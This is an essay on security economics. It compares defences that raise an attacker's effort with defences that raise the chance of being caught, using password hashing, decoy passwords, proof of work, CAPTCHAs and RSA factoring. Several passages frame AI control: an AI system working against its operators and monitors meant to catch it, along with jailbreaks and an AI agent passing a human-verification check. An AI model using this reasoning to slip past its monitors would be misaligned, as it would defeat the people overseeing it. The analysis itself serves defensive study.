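# Raising attackers' effort versus raising their chance of being caught in AI misuse defence and AI control

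## Raising effort, raising detection, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Defenders of a computer system, an AI model or a building can discourage deliberate attacks in two broad ways. An effort-raising defence makes each attempt require more time, money, skill or patience. A longer password does this by giving an attacker more combinations to guess. A detection-raising defence makes it more likely that somebody notices an attempt and acts on it. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures* (2005) gives an example from a newspaper column, the LoJack, a $695 hidden radio transmitter that silently summons the police after a car is stolen. A car with a LoJack is as easy to drive away as before, but no decal marks it, so thieves can't tell which cars have one and stealing any car becomes riskier.

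Many measures both increase the effort an attack takes and make the attacker more likely to be caught. A website that locks an account for an hour after five wrong passwords slows the guesser down and gives an administrator something to investigate. It still helps to distinguish the two effects, because AI is making repeated attempts easier, and this affects the two differently. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), guidance for security teams from the developer of the Claude models, warns that AI is rapidly reducing the resources, time and skill an attacker needs to find and exploit software flaws.

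The same guidance distinguishes friction from hard barriers. Friction makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible, as when a server limits how many requests it accepts per minute. A hard barrier is one that more attempts alone do not overcome. For example, if no network path connects the office laptops to the payroll database, an intruder on a laptop won't reach the database just by trying repeatedly. Anthropic expects friction to be much less effective against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps, and it recommends controls that hold even against "unlimited patience".

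The line between friction and a hard barrier is not always sharp. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key is, strictly speaking, only tedious, but at a trillion guesses a second the full search would take about ten billion billion years. Friction on that scale works as a hard barrier as long as nobody finds a shortcut.

### Three attackers

Defenders concerned with AI face three kinds of attacker. One is a person misusing a model, for instance someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud or a weapon. The developer's safeguards against misuse are refusal training, filters and monitors. Each attempt is a prompt or a conversation, and the attacker is looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help with something its safeguards should block.

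Another attacker is a person who uses AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) to attack somebody else's network. This person has the same motives as any other intruder and the same reasons to fear arrest, but labour is cheaper because the agents do the tedious parts for little more than the cost of computing.

The attacker may also be an AI system, rather than a person, acting against its operators. The field of AI control aims to limit the harm an AI system could do even if it were doing this. The UK's AI Security Institute treats this as a separate problem from misuse, because developers do not design misuse safeguards to withstand deliberate subversion by a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what people intended. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*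 (2026), that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control over advanced AI.

It is harder to say what an AI system stands to lose if its operators catch it. They can shut it down, retrain it or take away its access, and any of these would stop the attempt. Experiments are needed to find out whether the prospect of such responses changes the system's behaviour beforehand.

### Work factor and compromise recording

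The contrast between effort and detection is old in computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial, "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", that set out eight design principles for secure systems. They added two more from locks and safes, which they thought applied only imperfectly to computers.

Under the principle they called work factor, a designer compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days without a break to try them all. A computer testing a million a second, the other attacker they considered, would finish the same search in under half a second.

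Compromise recording is the principle that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace a stronger barrier. Saltzer and Schroeder described a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so its next user will know about the breach. If the papers were a military plan, the owners can then replace it, making the stolen copy worthless.

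They had separate reasons for doubting each. Smith (2012), a security writer who revisited the list, explains that attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding and exploiting flaws, which did not look like systematic trial and error. A designer could count possible passwords but had no comparable way to estimate how long it would take to find an unknown programming mistake. *Security Design Principles* (2013), published on Smith's website Cryptosmith, adds that "tiger teams", groups who tested systems by trying to break into them, had been finding such flaws systematically since the early 1970s. It says there was not yet enough experience to quantify the work involved.

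Compromise recording was difficult because a computer break-in leaves no physical damage, and an intruder who could alter the data could perhaps alter the record of the intrusion too. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned a proposal to deliberately build apparent flaws into a system and watch for anyone who tried to use them. They set it aside as a matter of counterintelligence, though later decoys use the same idea.

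According to Smith, most analysts now accept both principles. Work factor is the reason for requiring complex passwords and longer encryption keys, and security teams have seen enough other kinds of flaw to apply it more widely. Compromise recording survives in the event logs and audits that every serious system keeps. But one of the original difficulties remains. Smith notes that work factors for different kinds of attack often can't be compared, since guessing an encryption key takes a different sort of effort from scanning a network for a vulnerable server.

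### When an attempt pays

A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Suppose an attacker repeatedly attacks the same target. Each attempt takes money, time and trouble worth *c* in total. It succeeds with probability *s*, and the defender catches and stops the attacker with probability *d*. Otherwise the attempt fails without consequences, and the attacker can try again. The attacker gains *V* from success and loses *L* if caught.

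On average an attempt brings in *sV* and costs *c* + *dL*, so an attack pays if

*sV* > *c* + *dL*.

If an attack has a 1% chance of winning $5,000, each attempt is worth $50 before costs. With no chance of being caught, the attacker profits on average whenever an attempt costs less than $50. A defender who raises the cost to $60 deters attackers who compare cost with expected gain, but only until a new tool cuts the cost to, say, 60 cents. If the defender instead catches 9% of attempts and being caught costs the attacker $1,000, the expected penalty is $90 per attempt. That exceeds the $50 expected gain, so the attacker loses money on average even if attempts are free.

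Similar reasoning has a long history in the economics of crime, where Gary Becker's work of 1968 is the usual starting point. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, built a fuller version for companies deciding how much security to buy. They allow for an attacker who succeeds and gets caught afterwards, which the simple model leaves out, and they give separate penalties for successful and failed attacks. In their worked example an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of gaining $150,000. Expected penalties come to $2,000 if it succeeds and $1,000 if it fails. The attacker's average result is

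−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100,

and a rational attacker stays at home. The penalties make the difference here, because without them the attack would earn $1,000 on average. But nearly all the weight on the cost side is effort. Cut the $14,000 to $1,400, leave everything else alone, and the attack earns $12,500. A system can pass this kind of test comfortably with people as the attackers and fail it badly once software does the work.

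### Repeating until something happens

The inequality shows whether an attack is worth starting. It does not show how likely a persistent attacker is to get in. For that, add up the chances of succeeding at the first attempt, at the second after an uneventful first, and so on:

*s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)²*s* + … = *s*/(*s* + *d*).

Uneventful attempts only delay the point at which the attacker succeeds or gets caught. They don't change the odds between those two outcomes, which depend on how large *s* is relative to *d*. Similarly, a craps player who needs to roll a 4 before a 7 has three winning combinations of the dice and six losing ones, so they win one time in three, however many other numbers come up first.

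The formula does not include the cost of an attempt, *c*. With *s* = 1% and *d* = 0, a persistent attacker is certain to succeed eventually, after 100 attempts on average. The chance of success is about 63% within 100 attempts and reaches 95% after 299. The average cost of a success is *c*/*s*, or 100 times the cost of one attempt. If automation makes each attempt a hundred times cheaper, the average cost of a success also falls a hundredfold.

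The table keeps *s* at 1% and varies *d*, the chance of being caught on each attempt. With *d* = 9%, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time and gets caught the other 90%. Reducing the effort per attempt reduces the campaign's total effort but doesn't change these odds.

| Chance of being caught, per attempt | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts | Average spending at $10 an attempt | Average spending at 10 cents an attempt |
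|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 | $909 | $9.09 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | $500 | $5 |
| 9% | 10% | 10 | $100 | $1 |
| 49% | 2% | 2 | $20 | $0.20 |

Even a monitor that misses 99 attempts in 100 halves the chance of eventual success in this example, because the attacker has to get past it so many times. For the same reason, effort-raising measures that also lower *s* work much better with a monitor behind them. Without a monitor, lowering the chance of success from 1% to 0.1% just means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. With *d* at 9%, the same change lowers the chance of eventual success from 10% to about 1%.

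Capping an attacker's chance of success does not necessarily deter them. The expected profit over a whole campaign is (*sV* − *c* − *dL*)/(*s* + *d*), which is positive exactly when the expected profit from a single attempt is positive. An attacker who has nothing to lose and can make attempts with almost no effort will therefore go ahead, even though the campaign has a 90% chance of failing. Whether the defender can accept this depends on how much harm one success would do and how many attackers there are. If ten people try independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

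Schechter and Smith (2003) develop a similar model in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, where a thief knows of an unreported flaw in a software package that many organisations use, and robs them one after another. Each theft may expose the flaw, after which the manufacturer issues a patch and the thefts end. The flaw's value to the thief is the expected loot from one theft minus the expected fine, all divided by the chance of exposure. If each theft brings in $5,000 on average and the expected fine is $1,000, the flaw is worth $40,000 at a 10% chance of exposure per theft and $20,000 at 20%. Schechter and Smith point out that doubling the chance of exposure halves the thief's takings even if the police never catch anyone. Their formula leaves out the effort and expense of carrying out each theft, so it already describes an attacker who can repeat an attack without either.

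### When a caught attacker can return

All of this supposes that being caught ends the campaign. Often it does not. The thief whose flaw has been patched can look for another flaw or buy one, and someone whose account a company has closed may be able to open a new one. Suppose a caught attacker can return by paying a fee *r*, counting any delay and inconvenience as part of the fee. Detection now interrupts the series without ending it, so success is certain again and takes 1/*s* attempts on average. Each attempt costs *c* plus, with chance *d*, the fee. The expected cost of success is

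(*c* + *dr*)/*s*.

Detection has become one more cost to the attacker. With *s* = 1%, *d* = 9% and attempts at $10 each, a $50 fee for a fresh start after each detection raises the expected cost of success from $1,000 to $1,450. The fee matters more as attempts get cheaper. At 10 cents an attempt, it raises the expected cost from $10 to $460, so making attempts 100 times cheaper cuts the total only about threefold. This depends entirely on the $50 fee. If a fresh start costs 50 cents, the expected cost with 10-cent attempts drops to $14.50.

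The value of a detection-raising defence therefore depends on what the attacker loses when caught. Detection caps the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts if it leads to prison or the loss of something irreplaceable. If the attacker can easily get a new identity, the cap disappears, however accurate the monitor is. Much the same is true if the attacker uses many accounts at once, since losing one leaves the others running.

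### What the model assumes

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts may all fail for the same reason. Suppose half of a company's systems have a flaw that gives each attempt a 2% chance of success, and the other half have no flaw. The average chance of success per attempt is 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who kept trying with nobody watching would eventually get in. But an attacker who picks one system at random and keeps trying it gets in only half the time, because the chance of success, *s*, is zero on the systems without the flaw. A hard barrier in this model is likewise one where *s* is zero. Attempts at guessing a password aren't independent either, but this helps the attacker, because each wrong guess rules out a possibility and makes the next guess more likely to succeed.

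The model also holds *s* fixed, although attackers learn. If practice raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% while *d* stays at 9%, the cap on eventual success rises from 10% to 25%. Attackers can sometimes practise unobserved. Schechter and Smith warn that a thief can obtain a commercially packaged security tool and adapt the attack to it beforehand, so they favour customised detection systems that the thief cannot examine. Defenders also learn, and a failed attempt that reveals the attacker's method may lower *s* or raise *d* for the next attempt.

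Perhaps the largest assumption is that the defender responds. A log that nobody reads leaves *d* at zero. Defenders also choose how closely to watch, and attackers adjust to that choice. Game theorists study this as inspection games. Even a defender who is watching can be too slow. Schechter and Smith consider "parallel" thieves, who automate a break-in and hit many organisations before anyone can produce a patch. These thieves no longer need to worry about exposing the flaw, only about losing all the loot or being convicted, a risk that grows with each extra target. If every target adds one percentage point to that risk and all hold equal loot, the thief does best by attacking about fifty, with an even chance of losing everything.

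The speed of attempts therefore matters separately from their cost. The 10% cap holds if the defender has a 9% chance of catching each attempt, but with some monitoring, the chance of detection depends on how long the attacker is exposed. Suppose an administrator has a 9% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. If each attempt takes an hour, the cap is still 10%. If software makes the same attempt in a minute, the chance of being caught during any one attempt falls to about 0.16%, and eventual success rises to about 86%. Slowing the attempts back down to one an hour would restore the cap, even if it added nothing to the attacker's costs. Odlyzko (2003), in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, makes a similar point by comparing security to speed bumps, which slow an attack until other protections can take effect.

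## Stolen password files: slow hashing and decoy passwords

Most websites store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to run backwards. When a user logs in, the server hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file of hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match. Well-designed sites also add a different random string, called a salt, to each user's password before hashing it, so the thief has to attack each account separately.

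Someone guessing passwords online has to use the login page, where the site can count wrong guesses and lock the account. A thief who has the password file can guess offline on their own machines, where nobody can count the guesses or lock the account. Their chance of being caught while they are guessing, *d* in the attempt model, is therefore zero, and only the effort of guessing limits them.

Even online, a site that counts wrong guesses on each account can miss an attack. Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020) note in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* that a single guess cracks about 1% of Yahoo passwords. Someone who tries the most popular password once on each of 100 accounts can therefore expect to get into one of them, and no account records more than one wrong guess. The site has to count wrong guesses across accounts to notice this.

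### Deliberately slow hashing

Ordinary hash functions are very fast. Blocki and colleagues use Bitcoin miners' earnings in 2013 to estimate that one computation of SHA-256, a common hash function, costs about $7 × 10⁻¹⁵ on specialised chips. A thief with such chips gets about 140 trillion password guesses per dollar. The usual remedy is to deliberately slow the hash, for example by repeating it many times. The password manager LastPass was using 100,000 rounds when attackers breached it in 2015, which reduces the thief's guesses to about 1.4 billion per dollar.

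Slow hashing works because an honest user needs one hash per login while the thief needs millions. But if a site makes its hash 1,000 times slower, each login takes its servers 1,000 times as much computation, just as each guess does for the thief, and the servers must handle that load even at the busiest hour. Blocki and colleagues treat a delay of one second as about the most users will tolerate.

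They wanted to know how many passwords a thief who is only after money would crack within that limit. The thief tries passwords from most to least popular and stops when the next guess costs more than it is likely to earn. The thief therefore continues while *sV* > *c*, as in the attempt model, with nothing subtracted for the risk of being caught. Each failed guess rules out a password, which raises the chance of success, *s*, but the next password is rarer, which lowers it.

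To estimate these chances, Blocki and colleagues used frequency data on 70 million Yahoo passwords and found that the share of users cracked after *t* guesses per user is close to 0.0211 × *t*^0.2166. By this formula, a million guesses per user crack about 42% of accounts, and ten million crack about 69%. If the formula holds for even the rarest passwords, the chance that the next guess is right never falls below about 1 in 22 million. A thief who values a password at more than 22 million times the cost of a guess therefore has reason to keep guessing until it is cracked.

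With LastPass's 100,000 rounds, that threshold comes to about 1.6 cents per password. Reported black-market prices were $0.70 to $1.20 for Yahoo passwords, and $4 to $30 in an older survey. Blocki and colleagues allowed for prices to fall as the thief put more passwords up for sale, but the lowest value they considered was still 28 cents. They concluded that the slow hashing at Yahoo, Dropbox, LastPass and the dating site AshleyMadison almost certainly failed to protect most users.

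This predicts what a rational thief would do rather than counting the passwords thieves actually cracked, and it depends on some uncertain numbers. Few people share any given rare password, so nobody can check the formula for those passwords. Blocki and colleagues therefore also calculated, without using the formula, that a rational thief would crack at least 51% of the Yahoo passwords. The cost estimate assumes that the thief is willing to build or adapt specialised hardware. If each guess cost 100 times more, the threshold for LastPass would rise to about $1.60, and at the Yahoo prices the thief would give up on some accounts.

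Memory-hard hash functions, such as scrypt and Argon2, raise the thief's cost more than ordinary slow hashes do for the same login delay. They need a lot of memory as well as time, so doubling the length of the computation ties up twice as much memory for twice as long, which roughly quadruples the thief's cost. On the paper's assumptions, a memory-hard hash that takes a tenth of a second costs the thief about 350 times as much as an ordinary slow hash of the same duration. Blocki and colleagues calculate that if a thief values each password at $4, memory-hard hashing could keep the share of cracked passwords below 20% with an acceptable delay, while ordinary slow hashing would need more than 400 seconds per login. Users with the most popular passwords would remain exposed, because a thief can guess those passwords in so few attempts that no tolerable delay would protect them.

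### Longer secrets

Making the password longer multiplies the thief's work without slowing the server down. Each additional random lowercase letter multiplies the number of possible passwords by 26. At LastPass's settings, a password of eight random lowercase letters would cost about $73 to crack on average, and one of eleven would cost about $1.3 million. To protect the eight-letter password equally well, LastPass would have to make its hash 17,576 times slower, and a login that takes a hundredth of a second would then take about three minutes.

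The thief's work grows exponentially with the length of a random password, whereas slowing the hash multiplies it by a constant. But the letters have to be random, and people choose names, dates and familiar words. According to Blocki and colleagues, rules that demand capital letters or digits typically don't make passwords much stronger, and sometimes make them weaker.

**Random words are easier to remember.** *Spaced Repetition and Mnemonics Enable Recall of Multiple Strong Passwords* (2014) describes a study of passwords built from randomly chosen pairs of an action and an object. Each extra pair multiplies the cost of an offline attack by about 8,740. By the paper's estimate, two pairs are enough against a rational thief if each guess costs more than a millionth of a dollar. On specialised chips, each guess against LastPass's hashing cost less than a thousandth of that, so cracking two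 pairs would cost the thief about 3 cents, and three pairs about $230.

### The RSA records of September 2026

All these dollar figures go out of date as computing gets cheaper and attackers' software improves. A recent example comes from RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The owner of an RSA key publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number, meaning find the two primes, can read messages meant for the owner. Factoring is also offline work, because the number is public and an attacker can work on it for years without anyone noticing.

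In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from an old list of challenges. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the work took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). That record stood until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of the 862-bit RSA-260. In *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall quotes a member of the RSA-250 team who expected the larger number to take about three times as much computation. Hall's early report said that Lu had apparently not used AI, but a later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, says that graphics processors and AI agents helped.

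Sixteen days after Lu, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two primes and describes the method only as "with Claude". Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the computation ran on idle GPUs. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out at roughly 1,100 GPUs running around the clock. Claude contributed by adapting existing factoring software to GPUs.

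Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the standard formula for the number field sieve, the method used for all three records. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the state of RSA, attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. The problem itself was as hard as before, but part of the old work factor had been the expert labour of rewriting the software for faster hardware, and AI agents greatly reduced that labour.

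Over a longer period, the change is larger. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, September 2026) describes using a desktop computer to break a 512-bit key from a company that vouched for the identity of websites. The Netscape browser had shipped with that key in March 1999, a few months before researchers first factored a 512-bit challenge number. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. The team that factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 thought an academic effort might well manage 1,024 bits within a decade, but the public record is still 896 bits.

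RSA keys in common use today have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. If better engineering cut the work of factoring by another factor of a thousand, the gap would still be a factor of 35 million. Users could restore the original margin by adding about 440 bits to the key, which by the standard formula multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. The owner's computations grow roughly with the cube of the key's length, so they would take less than twice as long. To offset the same thousandfold improvement by slowing its password hash, a site would have to do a thousand times as much computation for every login.

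| Change by the defender | Attacker's work | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hash made 1,000 times slower | × 1,000 | × 1,000 computation per login |
| Memory-hard hash run for twice as long | about × 4 | × 2 time and × 2 memory per login |
| One more random letter in a password | × 26 | one more letter to remember |
| RSA key lengthened from 2,048 to about 2,490 bits | about × 1,000 | less than × 2 computation |

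A longer key or a slower hash helps only if attackers have no shortcut. AshleyMadison stored most passwords under a slow hash, but a programming error left some of them effectively protected only by MD5, a fast hash. A group of password crackers recovered about 11 million passwords in ten days. A large quantum computer would give attackers a shortcut against RSA because it could factor long numbers with far less work. McPherrin expects the 2,048-bit keys to be phased out soon for that reason.

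Mathematicians can also be wrong in thinking that a problem has no shortcut. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The refutation has no practical effect on passwords or keys. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

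Switching to a slower hash also doesn't protect a password file that has already been stolen, because the copy still uses the old hash and the thief can wait for faster hardware to guess the passwords. The site can still make the cracked passwords useless by having everyone choose new ones, but only if it knows about the theft. Attackers took the password hashes of 500 million Yahoo users in 2014, and the public did not learn of it until 2016.

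### Decoy passwords

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes a way to detect the theft of a password file. The thief may still crack every hash in the file, but using the results becomes risky. For each user, the site stores 20 hashes, one of the real password and 19 of decoys called honeywords. The user doesn't need to know about the decoys. A thief who cracks all 20 and picks one at random to log in with has a 5% chance of choosing the real password and a 95% chance of setting off an alarm.

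The site's main server must not store which of the 20 passwords is real, because the thief could steal that information along with the file. A second computer, the honeychecker, therefore stores the position of each user's real password in the list. When somebody enters a password that matches, say, the seventh hash, the server sends the number seven to the honeychecker, which raises the alarm if that isn't the position stored for that user. The honeychecker holds no passwords or hashes, so breaking into it alone doesn't let anyone log in.

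In the attempt model, *s* is 5% and *d* is 95%, and cheaper computing changes neither. A thief who can crack every hash instantly still has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real password. The chance of getting into three accounts without setting off an alarm is 1 in 8,000. Decoys therefore protect a site against large-scale use of a stolen file better than they protect a single account that a thief is set on entering.

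These odds require convincing decoys. If 19 entries are random strings and the twentieth is a pet's name followed by a year, the thief will pick the twentieth. Juels and Rivest call a method of generating decoys "flat" if no thief can do better than chance, but they think much weaker decoys would still be useful. If a thief has only a 25% chance of hitting a decoy on each account, trying ten accounts still carries a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm. But if a decoy closely resembles the real password, a user who mistypes one digit may enter the decoy by accident.

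The site must also protect the honeychecker, because a thief who gets both its list and the password file can ignore the decoys, leaving the site to rely on the strength of its hashes. Juels and Rivest suggest putting the honeychecker under separate administrators or on a different operating system, so that one break-in is less likely to expose both machines. The scheme also assumes that the intruder copies the file and leaves, since someone who stays on the server can capture real passwords as users log in.

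Somebody also has to act on the alarm. If a site only logs it, the thief can keep trying the 20 passwords until one works. An ordinary limit of five wrong guesses gives a 75% chance of locking the thief out before they find the real password. Juels and Rivest suggest a stricter limit when the wrong entries are decoys, because a decoy is much stronger evidence of a stolen file than a mistyped password is. They also list other options, including tracing the login, letting the intruder into an isolated imitation of the system, and making every user choose a new password.

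That last response gives the thief the most to lose. Suppose the thief has cracked a million accounts worth a dollar each. Trying to log in to one has an expected gain of 5 cents and a 95% chance of making the rest of the collection worthless on that site. The collection would still have some value elsewhere, because many people reuse passwords. The thief can try all 20 candidates on another site without decoys, and the first site's honeychecker will never receive a query.

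## Junk mail, CAPTCHAs and web scrapers: charging for each attempt

A slow password hash increases the computing time a thief needs for each guess. Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested a similar defence against junk mail in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. Sending the same message to a thousand people cost hardly more than sending it to one, but nobody wanted to pay postage on a note to a friend. The paper therefore proposed requiring senders to spend computing time instead of money.

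### Proof of work

In their scheme, which later became known as proof of work, the sender's computer has to solve a small puzzle for each message. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and discards the message if it is wrong or out of date. Solving a puzzle might take 10 seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Solving many puzzles together must take at least as much computing as solving them one by one, so a spammer with a million recipients would need about 116 days of computing.

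Hashcash, which Adam Back developed independently in 1997, is the best-known version. The sender's computer adds a number to the details of the message, hashes the result and tries further numbers until it finds a hash that begins with enough binary zeros. Each extra zero required doubles the expected work, while checking the answer still takes a single hash.

Because puzzle solutions are quick to check, they avoid the main drawback of slow password hashing, which is the load on the defender's own servers. But an honest sender still does as much work per message as a spammer. Dwork and Naor therefore let people list correspondents whose mail they would accept without a puzzle. Approved bulk mailers, such as conference organisers, could pay a fee to an authority that knew a shortcut for solving the puzzles.

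### Looking for a price that stops only spammers

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle should be, and concluded that no single level of difficulty would work. From industry estimates for mid-2004, they reckoned that the average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. A workable puzzle would have to allow that many messages while making spam unprofitable.

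They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to earn about another $1 a day from it. At a rate of 0.005 cents a message, each computer must send 40,000 messages a day, which a puzzle taking just over two seconds per message would prevent. But proof of work might push the rate back up to 0.1 cents, which spammers had charged in the past. An advertiser who made three sales per 100,000 messages could afford that rate if each sale brought in at least $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. Each computer would then need to send only 2,000 messages a day, and a puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to prevent that.

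Spammers could also use other people's computers, taken over with viruses. The owners pay for the electricity, so the only limit is how many puzzles each machine can solve in a day. Laurie and Clayton supposed that spammers controlled a million machines, a plausible number given the virus outbreaks of that year. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. An honest user's computer sending the average 60 messages a day would then spend nearly six hours a day on puzzles.

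Many honest senders are also far from average. Laurie and Clayton had a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, a few sent hundreds. The table shows how many customers would have hit each limit. The figures for bought computers allow for honest users' machines being up to four times slower than the spammer's.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer controls a million stolen computers |
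|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night, while many people at the time turned on their computers shortly before sending mail.

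### Varying the price by reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that senders need not all do the same amount of work. In the simpler of their two schemes, a sender with a new address must spend 350 seconds of computing time on each of the first 14 messages and 10 seconds on each one after that. If a spam filter flags a message, the requirement returns to 350 seconds for the next 14. In their simulation, with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

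Most of those 52 seconds come from the filter's mistakes. One false alarm means longer puzzles for 14 messages, and an honest sender gets a longer puzzle about one time in eight. At 60 messages a day, the puzzles would take 52 minutes.

The filter doesn't have to be very accurate. In a second paper, *When Proof of Work Works* (2006), Liu and Camp found that a filter catching only 60% of spam could still keep a spammer's average work at 348 seconds per message, because each flag increases the work required for the next ten messages. Dropping a flagged address doesn't help the spammer, since new addresses also face the high work requirement. In the attempt model, this is a re-entry fee, *r*, that a caught attacker cannot avoid.

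The scheme works only because it detects spam and uses the puzzle as a penalty. It also needs somebody to keep a record of each sender's behaviour. Microsoft was developing a central system of this kind, Penny Black, and Liu and Camp worried about how much Microsoft would learn from it about who was writing to whom.

A filter that catches 99% of spam could delete it instead of charging the sender. Charging has the advantage that an honest sender flagged by mistake loses some computing time rather than the message. This advantage apparently did not persuade mail providers to rebuild their systems, and Liu and Camp assumed that everyone would adopt the scheme at once. Levine (2025) called Dwork and Naor's invention a "clever idea" that "doesn't work in practice" when answering a similar proposal on a mailing list for network operators.

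### CAPTCHAs and the price of human labour

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that people can pass easily and computers can't. It requires visitors' attention rather than computing time. Websites began using these tests in the early 2000s to keep automated programs from opening accounts or posting comments in bulk.

Attackers responded by paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought answers from eight solving services, most of them for several months. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. They typically returned an answer in 14 seconds, and seven of the eight got between 86% and 89% right. Competition had cut the workers' pay from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010.

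Software was a poor substitute for human workers at the time. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to develop and gets 30% of its answers right. It would have to attempt more than 65 million CAPTCHAs before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand. Long before that, the site would probably notice an unusually high share of wrong answers and switch to a different puzzle, making the program worthless.

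At $1 per thousand, a CAPTCHA costs an attacker a tenth of a cent. Each spam message brought in only about a thousandth of a cent, so a spammer had to send about 100 messages from a new webmail account to recover that cost. If the provider shuts the account down sooner, the spammer loses money. The provider can also reserve more burdensome checks, such as a code sent to a phone, for accounts that look suspicious, so most honest users avoid them. Google was doing something like this, and Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to buy at any price.

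The same tenth of a cent matters much less when the attacker is after something more valuable. The security company F5 gives the example of someone trying a million stolen username and password pairs on another website, with one CAPTCHA to solve for each. Solving them all costs about $1,000. If 1.5% of the logins work, the attacker gets 15,000 accounts for about 7 cents each.

### AI solvers and behaviour scoring

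Image recognition has since made human workers unnecessary for many CAPTCHAs. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported that their program could pass all the picture challenges they tried on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which has visitors pick out objects such as traffic lights and buses. In July 2025 people using OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user, posted screenshots of it ticking a box to verify that it was human.

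In 2010, a site could make a $10,000 CAPTCHA-solving program worthless by changing its puzzle. General-purpose models make this defence less effective, because attackers don't need a new program each time if their model can follow the instructions for an unfamiliar puzzle. Harder puzzles also put off more legitimate users.

Many sites therefore now monitor visitors' behaviour instead of testing them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, introduced in 2018, normally shows no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be legitimate, and the site uses the score to admit the visitor, ask for further proof or block them. This raises attackers' chance of being caught, but it also wrongly flags some honest people whose browsing looks unusual, for instance because they block cookies. If a site's operator wants to admit AI agents working for real customers, detecting that a visitor is a machine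 is no longer enough to identify it as an attacker.

### Anubis and AI scrapers

Proof of work has returned as a defence against scrapers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect text for training AI models. Scrapers can overload small sites, and some ignore the file in which a site's owner asks bots to stay away. Anubis, a free tool that Xe Iaso released in January 2025, intercepts requests to a website and sends the visitor's browser a puzzle much like Hashcash's. As Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, a browser that finds a hash with enough leading zeros receives a signed cookie, which it sends with each later request.

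The zeros are hexadecimal digits, so each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. monsieuricon, who was testing settings for a Linux kernel site, found that six zeros took about 10 seconds on a small desktop computer. The owner of a twelve-year-old workstation reported 27 seconds. Four zeros would take the desktop about 0.04 seconds.

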